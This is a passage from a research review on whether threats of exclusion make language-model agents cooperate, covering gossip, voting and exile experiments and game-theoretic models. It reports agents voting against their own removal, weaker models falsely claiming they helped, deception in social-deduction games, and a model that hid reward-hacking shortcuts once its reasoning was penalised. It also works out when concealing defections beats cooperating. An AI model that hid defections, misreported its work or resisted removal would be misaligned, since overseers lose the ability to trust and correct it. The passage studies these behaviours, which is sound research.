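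Song and colleagues argue that this pattern is stable because an agent that refuses once gains 0.3 and loses it at the next encounter. But in their simplified description, an agent's opinion depends only on its own last move, so a partner that always refused would still get help every second time and would earn 0.5 over two encounters instead of 0.2. The trained networks use more information and may deter such a partner in some other way. Still, the description contains no punishment for defectors, so a high cooperation rate among agents that track reputation doesn't prove that they cooperate to avoid exclusion.

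### Strategies handed down between generations

Language-model agents can learn from one another's written strategies without any change to their weights. Vallinder and Hughes tested this with 12 agents that each wrote a strategy for the donor game and played 12 rounds. Each agent began with 10 units and, as donor, could give away any share of what it had. The recipient received twice the amount given. No two agents met twice, but a donor could see what its recipient had last given, what the recipient's partner in that exchange had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. The six richest agents survived to the next generation, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models from 2024.

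Average final resources reached the thousands in the best runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the hundreds with Gemini 1.5 Flash and only the tens with GPT-4o. Across generations, Claude's agents generally became more generous and GPT-4o's less so, while Gemini's showed no steady trend. Cooperation grew in three of Claude's five runs, where the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average. It failed in the other two, where the first generation gave away 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation has to start above some threshold, though five runs are too few to establish one.

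Exclusion in this game can be partial, because a donor can give less to a stingy recipient. One tenth-generation Claude strategy started by giving 62%, then based each gift mainly on what the recipient had last given, with a reduced gift for anyone who had given less than 24%. If such strategies leave stingy agents with fewer resources, generous agents should be more likely to survive. In the best Claude run, the survivors were increasingly generous in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. But the effect looks fairly weak, and Claude's new agents also tended to be more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read. The growth in cooperation may therefore be due as much to the model's tendency towards generosity as to any fear of losing donations.

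When the visible record was shortened from three steps to one, cooperation grew less with Claude and did not grow at all with Gemini. The agents may have needed the longer record to tell justified refusals from selfish ones, or the longer record may just have given them a better idea of how generous the population was.

In another version, donors could spend some of their wealth to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. Gemini's agents did so in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude's agents did so in only 0.06% of encounters, yet ended up richer than they had without the option. Either the possibility of punishment was enough to produce this gain, or it came from chance differences between runs.

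### Gossip in five tones

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested gossip more directly, using a system called ALIGN. Only the recipient sees whether a donor helps or refuses. The recipient then picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a short message about the donor in a permanent public log, which later donors can read before deciding whether to help. Messages don't directly change anyone's payoff, so gossip matters only if others act on it.

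Helping reduced the donor's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. Players alternated between giving and receiving, so a donor that helped gave up 1 now to protect a gift of 5 in the next round. With a discount factor of d, that gift is worth 5d now, so helping is worthwhile if d is at least 0.2. Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that public gossip can sustain cooperation when d ≥ c/b, where c is the donor's loss and b is the recipient's gain, and the game has no known end. Universal defection is also an equilibrium.

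The proof has two weak points that matter in practice. First, a recipient gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth about a donor, so a tiny cost or benefit could decide which it does, as with Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's voters. Second, the strategy in the proof has donors refuse anyone with a reported defection and recipients report every refusal, justified or not, so Ana would again do better to help Bo. The harsher rule from Friedman and Resnick's model, under which one defection ends all cooperation, avoids this problem but is just as fragile here. Messages in plain language could in principle explain why a refusal was justified, but in ALIGN the only witness to Ana's refusal is Bo.

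The experiments compared eight language models with and without gossip, telling them that the game would continue indefinitely and that they should maximise their own long-run payoff:

| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
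| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Zhu and colleagues call the first four reasoning models, and the rest are chat models. Without gossip, the reasoning models never helped anyone. They also usually did not help when the game had a known last round, even with gossip. When the discount rate was 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, cooperation with gossip fell to 0% for DeepSeek's reasoning mode and 1% for o4-mini. At a rate of 0.5, it was 80% and 97%. GPT-4o Mini cooperated almost always at every discount rate, so the loss of future help evidently did not affect its choices.

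The two strongest reasoners nearly fit the definition of learned avoidance, since they cooperate when they would lose something by being excluded and stop when they know they can't. But they didn't learn this by being excluded. In the DeepSeek runs with 100% cooperation, no agent defected, so there was nobody to shun. Each agent made only four decisions as a donor, and it read in its prompt that a permanent message about each one would be visible to all future agents. In the runs without gossip, it read that no one else would find out. The models worked out the consequences of a threat they had read about, and these results give no evidence that they would dislike exclusion if they lost nothing by it.

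After a defection, reasoning models criticised the donor in about three quarters of their messages, while chat models usually wrote something neutral. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had been told which number was good. Even then, several models cooperated less than they had with messages.

### Errors and false reports

Wu and Silva assume that agents gossip truthfully, and COOPER's main results depend on the same assumption. When Song and colleagues let agents manipulate the opinions they passed on, the cooperation rate among ten agents fell from 73% to 47%.

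ALIGN held up better against Zhu and colleagues' attacks. An agent that always defected and never gossiped received less help the longer the others dealt with it. In a harder test, two agents always defected, praised each other and made false accusations against everyone else. With most of the eight models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the two colluders, because they checked the log against their own experience and discounted reports that didn't fit. A newcomer can't do this because it has no experience to check the log against.

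The researchers also let donors report on themselves. Strong reasoning models continued to cooperate and mostly told the truth about it. Some weaker models refused to help and then claimed they had, which reduced their earnings in the long run because the recipients could contradict them.

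## Language-model agents that can vote a member out

In the gossip experiments, an agent with a bad reputation lost its donors one at a time, as each donor decided alone. A vote can remove an agent from the whole group at once, but only if enough members vote against it. Two studies of language-model agents look closely at such votes. One replicates an experiment with people, and the other lets agents write their own laws, including laws that exile members.

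### A human experiment rebuilt with GPT-4o

In the experiment by Feinberg and colleagues described earlier, people gave more when they could gossip, and more still when they could also vote to bar someone from the next round. Giving rose from round to round in the voting game, but fell in the gossip game and in the game with neither option.

Cross and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o agents, in sessions of 24. Every agent played a character, such as an altruistic charity director or a ruthless executive, and answered questions about the other players before each decision. These agents gave more when they could gossip, but being able to vote as well made no significant difference. The researchers then tried adding another question. One version told the agent to work out the best strategy for its long-term earnings and to focus on "selfishly maximizing" them. Another asked how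 the agent felt about its situation. The table gives the average total contribution over six rounds, out of a possible 60 points:

| | Plain game | Gossip | Gossip and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17.5 | 29.8 | 42.9 |
| Agents | 27.4 | 35.5 | 36.7 |
| Agents with the strategy question | 12.5 | 30.4 | 35.8 |
| Agents with the emotion question | 29.1 | 36.8 | 34.6 |

Only the agents with the strategy question gave significantly more when they could vote, as people did. The vote added about 5 points to the effect of gossip for these agents, compared with 13 for people. Agents with the emotion question gave slightly but significantly less when they could vote.

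In the voting game, agents that saw the strategy question gave about as much as agents that did not. The question changed contributions where the threat of a vote was weaker or absent, cutting them by more than half in the plain game. So the vote mostly offset selfishness that the prompt had introduced.

Under these payoffs, a selfish agent has good reason to respond this way. A player who gives nothing while the others give everything gains 5 points, but a player excluded from such a round misses out on 20. Giving is therefore the better choice if holding back has at least a one-in-four chance of getting the player excluded from the next round. Agents that cooperate for this reason behave as learned avoidance predicts, but they worked it out from the rules and a few rounds of play, without any training.

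The emotion question asked for a description of feelings, which then became part of the prompt, whereas the steering experiments with emotion vectors changed a model's internal state. Asking the question also changed contributions by only about two points in each game, so the reversed order is weak evidence about how fear would affect an agent.

Cross and colleagues chose their final design because it matched the human results. It reproduced five of the six patterns they were looking for, but contributions in the gossip game stayed level instead of falling. Because they selected the design for its match, the match doesn't show that people and agents cooperate for the same reasons. GPT-4o's training data may also have included descriptions of the original experiment, which was published in 2014. Recall can't fully explain the match, though, because the same model reproduced the effect of voting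 with one prompt and reversed it with another.

In another test, the agents could talk openly before each round of the voting game. Contributions rose from 35.8 to 38.2 points, and the gain was especially clear in the first round, when agents had no earlier rounds to guide them.

### Punishing when nobody will know

Votes in this game are anonymous, so an agent can't improve its reputation by voting against a free-rider. Another experiment by Cross and colleagues, also based on a study of people, tested whether agents will punish selfish behaviour when they get no credit for doing so.

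An agent watched a player keep all of the $10 that he could have shared. The agent could then pay $2 to take $6 from him. In a second game, a new player decided how much money to entrust to the agent. That money tripled before it reached the agent, who chose how much to return. When the new players knew what the agents had done, they entrusted about 50% of their money to agents who had paid to punish the first player and 41% to those who had not. The extra trust was justified, since the punishers returned 55% of what they received and the others returned 45%.

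When agents knew that the new player would learn of their choice, 64.8% punished, compared with 48.9% when they knew it would stay private. Cross and colleagues attribute the difference to concern for reputation, and the remaining punishment to an intrinsic wish to enforce fairness.

The difference is good evidence that these agents respond to an audience. The private rate is harder to interpret, because each character description included how cooperative the character tended to be. In early runs without characters, every agent punished. The private rate may therefore depend mainly on which characters the researchers wrote.

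### A fishery that cannot feed everyone

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave agents much more power over one another. In a game called GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each needs 7 fish per round, from its catch or its savings, and starves if it has fewer. After each round, the remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity. A full lake can therefore supply half its capacity every round. Rehm created three levels of scarcity by changing the capacity:

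| | Capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Fish that five agents need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Duress | falls from 100 to 65 | falls to 32.5 | 35 |
| Fatal scarcity | falls from 100 to 56 | falls to 28 | 35 |

Under duress, all five agents can barely survive if they make good use of the early rounds, when fish are still plentiful. Under fatal scarcity, the lake eventually feeds only four, so one agent must leave or starve unless the group has saved enough.

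After fishing, the agents discuss what to do, and each may propose a law written as a short computer program. A law can limit catches, redistribute savings or remove members. Before the vote, software runs the program on a copy of the game. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, including the names of any agents it would remove. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and runs automatically in every later round.

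Rehm tested eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, running each model five times at each level of scarcity. Under abundance, lawmaking raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 52.5% to 75%, but the gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Under duress, the share was 5% with or without laws, and under fatal scarcity it rose only from 0% to 2.5%.

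The agents often proposed exile but almost never approved it. Of their 2,171 proposals, 17% named one or more members to be removed immediately. Only 1.6% of these exile proposals passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits. About a quarter of the exile proposals were made when resources were abundant and nobody needed to leave.

Concern for their own place explains only part of the agents' resistance to removal laws. Under fatal scarcity, agents voted for a law 6% of the time when it would have removed them, and only 18% of the time when it would have spared them. In one unusual run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents passed a law that removed four of the five members, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. The code included a description of a fair lottery but actually favoured whoever had played the fewest rounds. The run was the only one of the 40 under fatal scarcity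 in which nobody starved.

Most groups stopped looking for members to exile when they had another solution. In further runs under fatal scarcity, Rehm gave each group a treasury of 100 units, more than enough to cover a shortfall of 7 fish per round for the whole game. The share of proposals that could remove a member fell from 23% to 6%, and the share of runs without starvation rose to 27.5%. Ten of the 11 groups that avoided starvation kept all five members.

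Extended reasoning, which lets a model think at length before it answers, raised survival by the same amount but in the opposite way, with agents proposing and approving more exile laws. All 11 successful groups removed somebody. When one agent was made dictator, every exile law took effect without a vote, but only 15% of these groups avoided starvation. Timing may have been part of the problem. Across Rehm's runs, all seven groups that first removed a member in the opening three rounds avoided starvation, compared with one of the six that first did so in round 6 or later. This evidence is only suggestive, because healthier groups may have acted sooner.

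### Exile now and exile later

Rehm took a law from one of the runs and changed when it would take effect. The law restricted catches once fish ran low, then removed any agent without enough fish to live on. In one version, the removal happened immediately and the ballot named the victim. In another, the removal was deferred until the stock had fallen further, so the ballot listed no effects. Only 8% of voters approved the immediate removal, while 55% approved the deferred one. In a harmless version, the law adjusted the same agent's catch limit instead of removing it, and 60% of voters approved the immediate change and 63% the deferred one.

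These two versions differ in both timing and naming, so a follow-up experiment separated them:

| | Ballot does not name the victim | Ballot names the victim |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate removal** | 15% approve | 9% approve |
| **Deferred removal** | 55% approve | 33% approve |

Deferring the removal had the larger effect. When the removal was deferred, naming the voter as the victim lowered approval of the law from 54% to 15%, while naming somebody else lowered it from 56% to 51%. At least two thirds of voters mentioned the deferred removal when explaining their votes, so they had not simply overlooked it.

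For the threat of expulsion to be credible, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's tribe needed members who would expel Uurguu when the time came. Rehm's agents seldom choose to expel anyone on the spot, but many will approve a rule that does it later. Because the rule runs automatically, no agent has to agree to the expulsion when it happens. A group of such agents could therefore end up under a credible threat that most of them would refuse to carry out themselves.

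In this case the threat would encourage the wrong behaviour, because the law removes agents that have caught too little and so gives an agent that fears it a reason to catch more. Under fatal scarcity, exile is meant to leave fewer agents to feed, and the exiled agent may have done nothing wrong. Rehm's votes are evidence of how agents treat exclusion, but they don't test whether the threat of it makes agents cooperate.

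Voters did care about fair procedure. In a separate set of ballots, Rehm told some voters that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. The proposed law involved none of these, and approval of removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points. Telling voters that the removed agent would not survive lowered approval by only 10 points. A standard of proof might make agents like these less likely to exclude somebody wrongly, but it could also protect a defector who hides the evidence.

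### Voting on one's own removal

Agents nearly always wrote exile laws as general rules, then saw in the preview which members the rule would remove. When scarcity was fatal and agents had no extended reasoning, they voted for their own laws 66% of the time if the preview named only others, and 19% of the time if it named the agent that wrote the law. For one model, Qwen 3.5 122B, the figures were 85% and 3%.

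To test what could change such votes, Rehm collected 5,760 votes on a law that removed one named agent. The prompts varied the level of scarcity, the victim and a short opening note. Without a note, models voted for their own removal in 34% of cases under fatal scarcity, when leaving could save the others, compared with 8% under duress and 4% under abundance.

The notes had an even larger effect. Under fatal scarcity, models accepted their own removal 91% of the time after a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after a note about self-interest. Each note was several sentences long and fairly direct, though Rehm attributes the difference to a single sentence of framing. One note praised members who accept hard rules and promised that the community's survival would reward their sacrifice. The other told the model to put its own survival first and be sceptical of proposals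 to remove it, so the models were largely following instructions.

Rehm also combined these notes with information about what would happen to the removed agent. Some voters read that it would go on to a successful career elsewhere, and others that it would not survive for long. This comes close to the test for general aversion proposed earlier, in which exclusion no longer harms the agent. The table shows how often models accepted their own removal under fatal scarcity, with 80 votes in each cell:

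| | No information about its fate | Success elsewhere | Unlikely to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note on duty or self-interest | 34% | 43% | 23% |
| Duty to the community | 91% | 86% | 74% |
| Self-interest | 2.5% | 31% | 2.5% |

When models with the self-interest note were also promised success elsewhere, the share of their votes for leaving rose from 2.5% to 31%. Learned avoidance predicts a rise, but most of their votes were still against leaving. Averaged over all three levels of scarcity, models that read only about success elsewhere approved another agent's removal 51% of the time and their own 21% of the time.

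That 30-point gap is the best sign of a general aversion in these experiments. It isn't conclusive, because the prompt also included a rule that every agent needed 7 fish per round to survive, and a model may not have treated the promise of a new career as credible. The models also played no rounds outside the group, so their choices weren't based on experience of it.

Extended reasoning tends to weaken the models' aversion to leaving, if they have one. Rehm compared matching votes from five models with and without extended reasoning. With it, 155 votes changed from opposing the model's own removal to supporting it, and 44 changed the other way. In explaining the switched votes, the models mentioned necessity and trade-offs more often than they had without extended reasoning, and mentioned harm about as often.

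### Milder sanctions

Language-model agents also tend to avoid punishing one another in games without expulsion votes. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026) had groups of six agents write their own rules by proposing and voting on amendments. In 30 runs across three games, no group proposed that agents take a loss to punish one another. In 29 of the runs, the group adopted penalties that were supposed to apply automatically, such as a smaller share of resources for anyone who contributed too little, but the simulation didn't enforce them.

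The rules make the absence of punishment less surprising. Only the public goods game, played in ten of the runs, had a specific action for paying to punish another player. In that game, an overseer eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds, so spending money on punishment was risky.

The best rules that an automated search found for the public goods game told agents to contribute everything, announce that they would do so, and spend one token punishing a player who had contributed less. Groups given rules from this search did much better than groups that wrote their own. But the order to contribute may have been enough by itself, because agents apparently never punished anyone. The conflict score for this game, as defined in the paper's appendix, counts tokens spent on punishment, and it was zero in every run. When Niranjani and colleagues changed the game so that contributing destroyed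 value, agents with these rules kept contributing and did worse than agents with no rules.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents chose each round between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group with no sanctions. People in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, but none of the models punished more often than it rewarded. Models without extended reasoning never free-rode, defined here as giving a quarter of their tokens or less. The reasoning model o1-mini free-rode 69% of the time, and o1-preview 51% of the time in its only run.

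o1-mini chose the group without sanctions 72% of the time, which gave it an attractive outside option. Its stated reason for one such choice was that contributing nothing would earn it the most when there was no way to enforce cooperation.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and later results suggest that reasoning doesn't always lead to free-riding. In the gossip experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the reasoning models never helped anyone when there was no gossip, but the two strongest helped almost every time when there was. The strategy question had a similar effect on GPT-4o. Thinking about payoffs seems to make agents depend more on sanctions. A developer who relies on the threat of exclusion therefore has more reason to worry about a strong reasoner if the threat fails.

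Smaller models may not follow the payoffs. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes play a ten-round public goods game. Allowing players to punish one another lowered final-round contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens out of 20, whereas in people it raises them by about 12. Three of the six models punished generous players more than stingy ones, so giving more offered no protection. These findings are tentative, partly because the software counted any reply it could not read as a decision not to punish.

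Teo uses *level-k theory* to interpret how the models play. A level-0 player chooses without reasoning about the others, a level-1 player gives the best response to level-0 players, and so on. According to Teo, a model retrieves a level that fits the general type of game and keeps to it as the game develops. For example, the largest model gave more in a game with no fixed end than in one with ten rounds. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model nearly always gave as much as before.

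An agent like that might react to a rule about expulsion but not adjust its behaviour as votes against it increased. However, the largest model in the study had only 32 billion parameters, and Teo notes that more capable models in another study did defect in the last round.

Agents may respond better to punishment when their prompts specify how to respond. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025), eight agents in two groups split restaurant bills and could cheat by ordering the expensive meal. The researchers gave each agent a strategy. A "reluctant cooperator" defects until it is punished, then always cooperates. A "moralist" punishes defectors and anyone who fails to punish them, much like a player following Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's Banishment strategy. The researchers report that punishment reinforced cooperation. But the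 reluctant cooperators had been instructed to cooperate once punished, so their behaviour is not evidence that agents learn from punishment.

### The threat, the prompt or the story

None of these experiments trained a model under the threat of exclusion. The agents read about the threat in their prompts, sometimes along with a record of earlier rounds. Their behaviour could come from the payoffs, other instructions in the prompt, or patterns the model learned from human writing about outcasts and exile.

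Payoffs affected some agents' behavior. GPT-4o agents given the same strategy question in their prompts gave more when others could vote them out. Rehm's models became more willing to leave as food became scarcer, even without a note. But the size of the effect depended on the prompt. GPT-4o responded to the vote only when told to think about its earnings, and a few sentences about duty or self-interest could reverse most of the votes on a model's own removal.

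Human writing could explain some of what remains. It is full of people who demand a fair hearing before anyone is banished, or find it easier to approve a harsh rule than to condemn someone by name. But this explanation fits almost any humanlike result, including the opposite of what Rehm found.

Researchers can test whether wording affects agents' behavior by changing the words while keeping the payoffs the same. Teo did this for punishment, calling it a "deduction", a "fee" or "points" in some runs, and found that harsher words did not consistently lower contributions. Nobody in these studies tested expulsion this way, for instance by comparing "exile" with "sitting out a round".

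A more demanding test would keep the word "exile" but let exiles earn more than members. An agent that follows the payoffs should then try to get expelled, while one that follows human stories about outcasts should still try to stay. Rehm's note about a successful career elsewhere is a mild version of this test. Models that read only that note voted against their own removal more than half the time, even when the lake could not feed everyone.

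## Hiding and lying to avoid exclusion

In most of the voting games described so far, players could see what the others had done, so an agent that wanted to stay in the group had little choice but to cooperate. Much of the work people give AI agents is harder to observe. An agent can claim to have run a test that it skipped, and the agents it works with may never find out. The third step of the hopeful argument, that cooperating is the easiest way to avoid exclusion, therefore depends on how hard it is to hide a defection.

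### When hiding pays

In the prisoner's dilemma used to illustrate the cooperation condition, an agent gains 1 point by defecting. With a discount rate of 0.9 and nothing to earn outside the group, it loses 27 points if it is permanently excluded. Suppose the others notice an open defection one time in five. The expected loss from defecting openly is then 0.2 × 27 = 5.4 points, which is more than the 1 point gained.

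Now suppose the agent can give up half a point to hide its defection, perhaps by deleting a log or writing a misleading report, and that this cuts the detection probability to 0.01. The expected loss falls to 0.27 points. Defecting and hiding it earns the agent 1 − 0.5 − 0.27 = 0.23 points more than cooperating.

More generally, let k be the cost of concealment, h the probability that the others detect a hidden defection, and L the loss from exclusion. Hidden defection is better than cooperation when

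T − R > k + h · L

and better than open defection when

(q − h) · L > k

A larger L makes the second inequality easier to satisfy, but the first one harder. The table shows what this means in the example, with each payoff measured against cooperating:

| Loss from exclusion | Open defection | Hidden defection | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.60 | +0.48 | Defect openly |
| 27 | −4.40 | +0.23 | Defect and hide it |
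| 60 | −11.00 | −0.10 | Cooperate |

The worry that harsh sanctions only produce better liars is therefore partly right. As exclusion gets harsher, both cooperating and hiding become more attractive than open defection. Hiding is the best choice when the loss from exclusion is between about 2.6 and 50 points, and cooperating is the best choice when the loss is greater. If concealment cut the detection probability to 0.001, the loss would have to exceed 500 points to make cooperating the best choice, and if the others never detected a hidden defection, no loss would be large enough.

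Developers can't always increase the loss from exclusion. When that loss is 27 points, they could instead catch 2% of hidden defections rather than 1%, or make concealment reduce an agent's payoff by 0.75 rather than 0.5. Either change would make cooperation the best choice. Fairly rare audits of agents' reports could be enough if agents expect them.

An agent that learns by trial and error may not expect to be penalized for hiding its defections. If the other agents catch only one in a hundred, it could learn that hiding is safe, however severe the penalty.

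### Cooperators have mistakes to hide

By the same arithmetic, honest agents have a reason to hide their mistakes if the group punishes mistakes as defections. An agent that has made a mistake can expect to lose 5.4 points if it does nothing. If it hides the mistake, it loses 0.5 points and can expect to lose another 0.27, for a total of 0.77. Harsher exclusion makes hiding more attractive compared with doing nothing, and the agent can no longer choose to cooperate because the mistake has already happened.

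An agent that defects by mistake could admit it, but then detection is certain and the agent loses 27 points unless the group is lenient. To get agents to admit mistakes, the group would have to set the penalty for an admitted mistake below 0.77 points. That is less than the 1 point an agent gains by defecting, so an agent could defect on purpose, call it a mistake and still have a net gain.

One solution is to distinguish mistakes from defections, as Johnson's protocol is meant to do. Another is to increase the loss from hiding mistakes. If the others caught 2% of hidden mistakes, hiding one would lose an agent 1.04 points, and a penalty between 1 and 1.04 points would both deter defection and encourage agents to admit mistakes. Better auditing widens this very narrow range.

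Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a loosely analogous case in which the training process, rather than other agents, penalized a model's written reasoning. Under this penalty, talk of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Why a victim might not report

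Even when a defector hides nothing, the rest of the group may depend on the victim to tell them about the defection. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, ask whether the victim would want to report it.

In their example, Ann, Bob and Carol meet in pairs at random times, and only the two who meet know what happened. At each meeting, both choose how much effort to make. An effort of a lowers a player's own payoff by a² and raises the partner's by a + a². If both make the effort, each ends up with a. A player who shirks while the other works gets a + a², which is a² more. This extra gain grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so more ambitious cooperation needs a stronger threat to sustain it. Players can withhold evidence about past meetings but can't invent any.

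Suppose players meet often enough, and care enough about the future, that all later meetings with one partner are worth as much as one cooperative meeting today. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If Ann and Bob rely only on each other, shirking gains a² and loses future cooperation worth a. They can sustain an effort of 1, where the two are equal.
2. If Carol automatically learned of everything, Ann would lose both partners by cheating either one. The loss would be 2a, enough to sustain an effort of 2.
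3. In fact, Carol learns that Ann cheated Bob only if Bob tells her. If he does, both of them shun Ann for good. Bob and Carol then have only each other to lose, so they can sustain an effort of only 1. Bob gets 1 today and future cooperation worth another 1, a total of 2.
4. If Bob says nothing, Carol still expects the higher effort. At an effort of 2, he can shirk while she works and collect 2 + 4 = 6. Even at an effort of 1.25, he can collect about 2.8.
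5. Bob therefore tells the truth only if the effort was no higher than 1 to begin with, and the players could have sustained that without any ostracism.

Ann's permanent exclusion leaves Bob with less to lose if he deceives Carol. He had been honest with Carol partly because Ann would have shunned him too for deceiving her, and now he has lost Ann anyway. This is true even though Bob isn't afraid of Ann and doesn't mind punishing her.

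Ali and Miller prove that the result holds for larger groups. In any equilibrium with permanent ostracism, no player can expect to earn more than he could if each pair enforced cooperation on its own. In their proof, they consider a player who has been cheated by everyone except his current partner. Like Bob, he has no other partners left to lose.

Forgiveness restores the incentive to report. If Ann will eventually return, Bob can look forward to working with her again, and by cheating Carol he would put that off, because he would have to wait for forgiveness himself. With n players who meet at rate λ and discount the future at rate r, temporary ostracism can do better than permanent ostracism if

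r < 2λ(n − 3)

In the example, r and λ are equal, so four players are enough. In Ali and Miller's arrangement, each guilty player is forgiven and returns at a separate random moment. If all the guilty players returned at once, the arrangement would be no better than permanent ostracism, since Bob would be back as soon as Ann was.

This complicates the earlier comparison, in which one-round exclusion needed ten times the detection probability of permanent exclusion. That comparison treated detection as independent of the sanction. If victims report defections only when exclusion is temporary, the milder sanction could deter defection better because people would hear about more defections.

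The theorem depends on meetings being private. If everyone knows that Bob met Ann, his silence reveals that he is hiding something, and permanent ostracism works again. Ali and Miller suggest that partners could sign and time-stamp a document before each meeting and file it in a public repository. AI agents could do this easily, perhaps through a registry like ERC-8004. But the partners would also need verifiable evidence of what happened at the meeting. If others could verify only when they met, Ann and Bob would both prefer to claim that the meeting went well. Rewarding Bob for reporting can raise the limit on cooperation but doesn't remove it.

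We don't yet know whether language-model agents would act like Bob. In the gossip experiments by Zhu and colleagues, reasoning models usually criticised donors that had refused to help, but the models had nothing to gain by keeping quiet. A better test would let a victim profit from an unsuspecting third agent.

### Games with secret roles

Much of the evidence about deception under threat of exclusion comes from social deduction games, in which a few players have a secret, hostile role and the rest try to vote them out. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us* with four to eight players, all using the language model Llama 3.2. Most players are crewmates, who complete tasks around a map, while the impostors kill crewmates and try to avoid suspicion. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting,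 the survivors talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject.

A second language model classified the players' statements. Of the statements it classified as deceptive, 91% were *equivocation*, meaning vague or noncommittal talk that misleads without being strictly false, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened". Another 2% were falsehoods. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages models from stating falsehoods but leaves them free to be vague. However, equivocation was also the most common form of deception recorded among crewmates, who had no killings to cover up, so some of it may have been ordinary vagueness.

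Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections, with a correlation of 0.57. The researchers interpret this as a response to social pressure, but it may simply reflect the number of meetings, since each ejection requires one and more meetings produce more talk of every kind. Equivocation was just as strongly correlated with the proposals and instructions that made up most of the conversation.

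Deception didn't reliably help, since neither equivocation nor outright lying predicted which side won. In the bidding games of *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents given permission to deceive also did so more but didn't win more often. If agents are this bad at lying, hiding a defection may not make detection much less likely, which favours cooperation. But these bidding agents had not yet had a chance to learn from earlier games, and training that rewards staying in the group would reinforce whichever lies worked.

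Language models may already deceive about as well as people do in casual play. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared 35 games of *Mafia* among GPT-4o agents with 28 games among people recruited online. In the agents' games, two mafia members hid among eight bystanders. The researchers gave the transcripts, with the players' roles removed, to another model and asked it to name two mafia members:

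| | Agents' games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one correctly | 52% | 59% |
| Same, by guessing at random | 38% | 40% |
| Named both correctly | 8% | 13% |

Kao and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the agents deceive better than humans. They ran the detector on most games several times, each time up to a later day, and a difference of six or seven percentage points could easily be chance with so few games. The difference reversed on the fourth day, although few games lasted that long. The agents also wrote about 110 words per message, compared with six for people. The detector measures how well the mafia blend in with the bystanders, which may be easier when every player is a copy of the same polite model.

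### False declarations without a secret role

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which nobody had to lie, unlike an impostor, who has to deceive others to win. The game had 20 agents based on GPT-5 mini. Each agent builds up industry and military force, both of which can wear down a shared biosphere. It can attack one neighbour per turn and take some of its industry, and an agent that loses all its industry is out of the game. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. In most versions, agents also tell their neighbours whom they intend to attack next, if anyone.

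The researchers compared about 18,700 of these declarations with what the agents then did. Even when the prompt gave no permission to lie, 44% of declarations were false, and with permission, 65% were. Most false declarations were bluffs, in which an agent threatened an attack and didn't carry it out, or diversions, in which it named one target and attacked another. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4% to 2% of declarations. Permission to lie doubled the share of diversions, from 17% to 34%, but had little effect on broken promises of peace.

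Some of these "lies" may just be changes of plan. An agent might announce an attack, then call it off because its target has built up a large army, and the researchers would record a bluff. The effect of permission shows that agents can mislead on purpose, but the 44% is better read as an upper limit on how often they did so unprompted.

Some runs of the game included a record of how truthful each neighbour had been, which agents could have used to single out known liars for attack. This was the closest the game came to a threat of exclusion. The record did not change the overall rate of false declarations, but it reduced broken promises of peace. Bhandary and colleagues suggest that these betrayals may have been rare because agents feared retaliation, a pattern that a model could have picked up from its training data. If so, fear of retaliation made agents avoid the most blatant kind of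 lie without making them more honest overall.

### Lying with and without the threat

An experiment can show that a threat causes lying only if it also runs the same task without the threat. Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) built such an experiment from 20 Questions in *Lying to Win*. A model chooses an object from a short list and answers a few yes-or-no questions about it. The researchers then copy the conversation several times and ask about a different remaining object in each copy. An honest model should say yes in exactly one copy. If it says no in all of them, it has denied its own choice.

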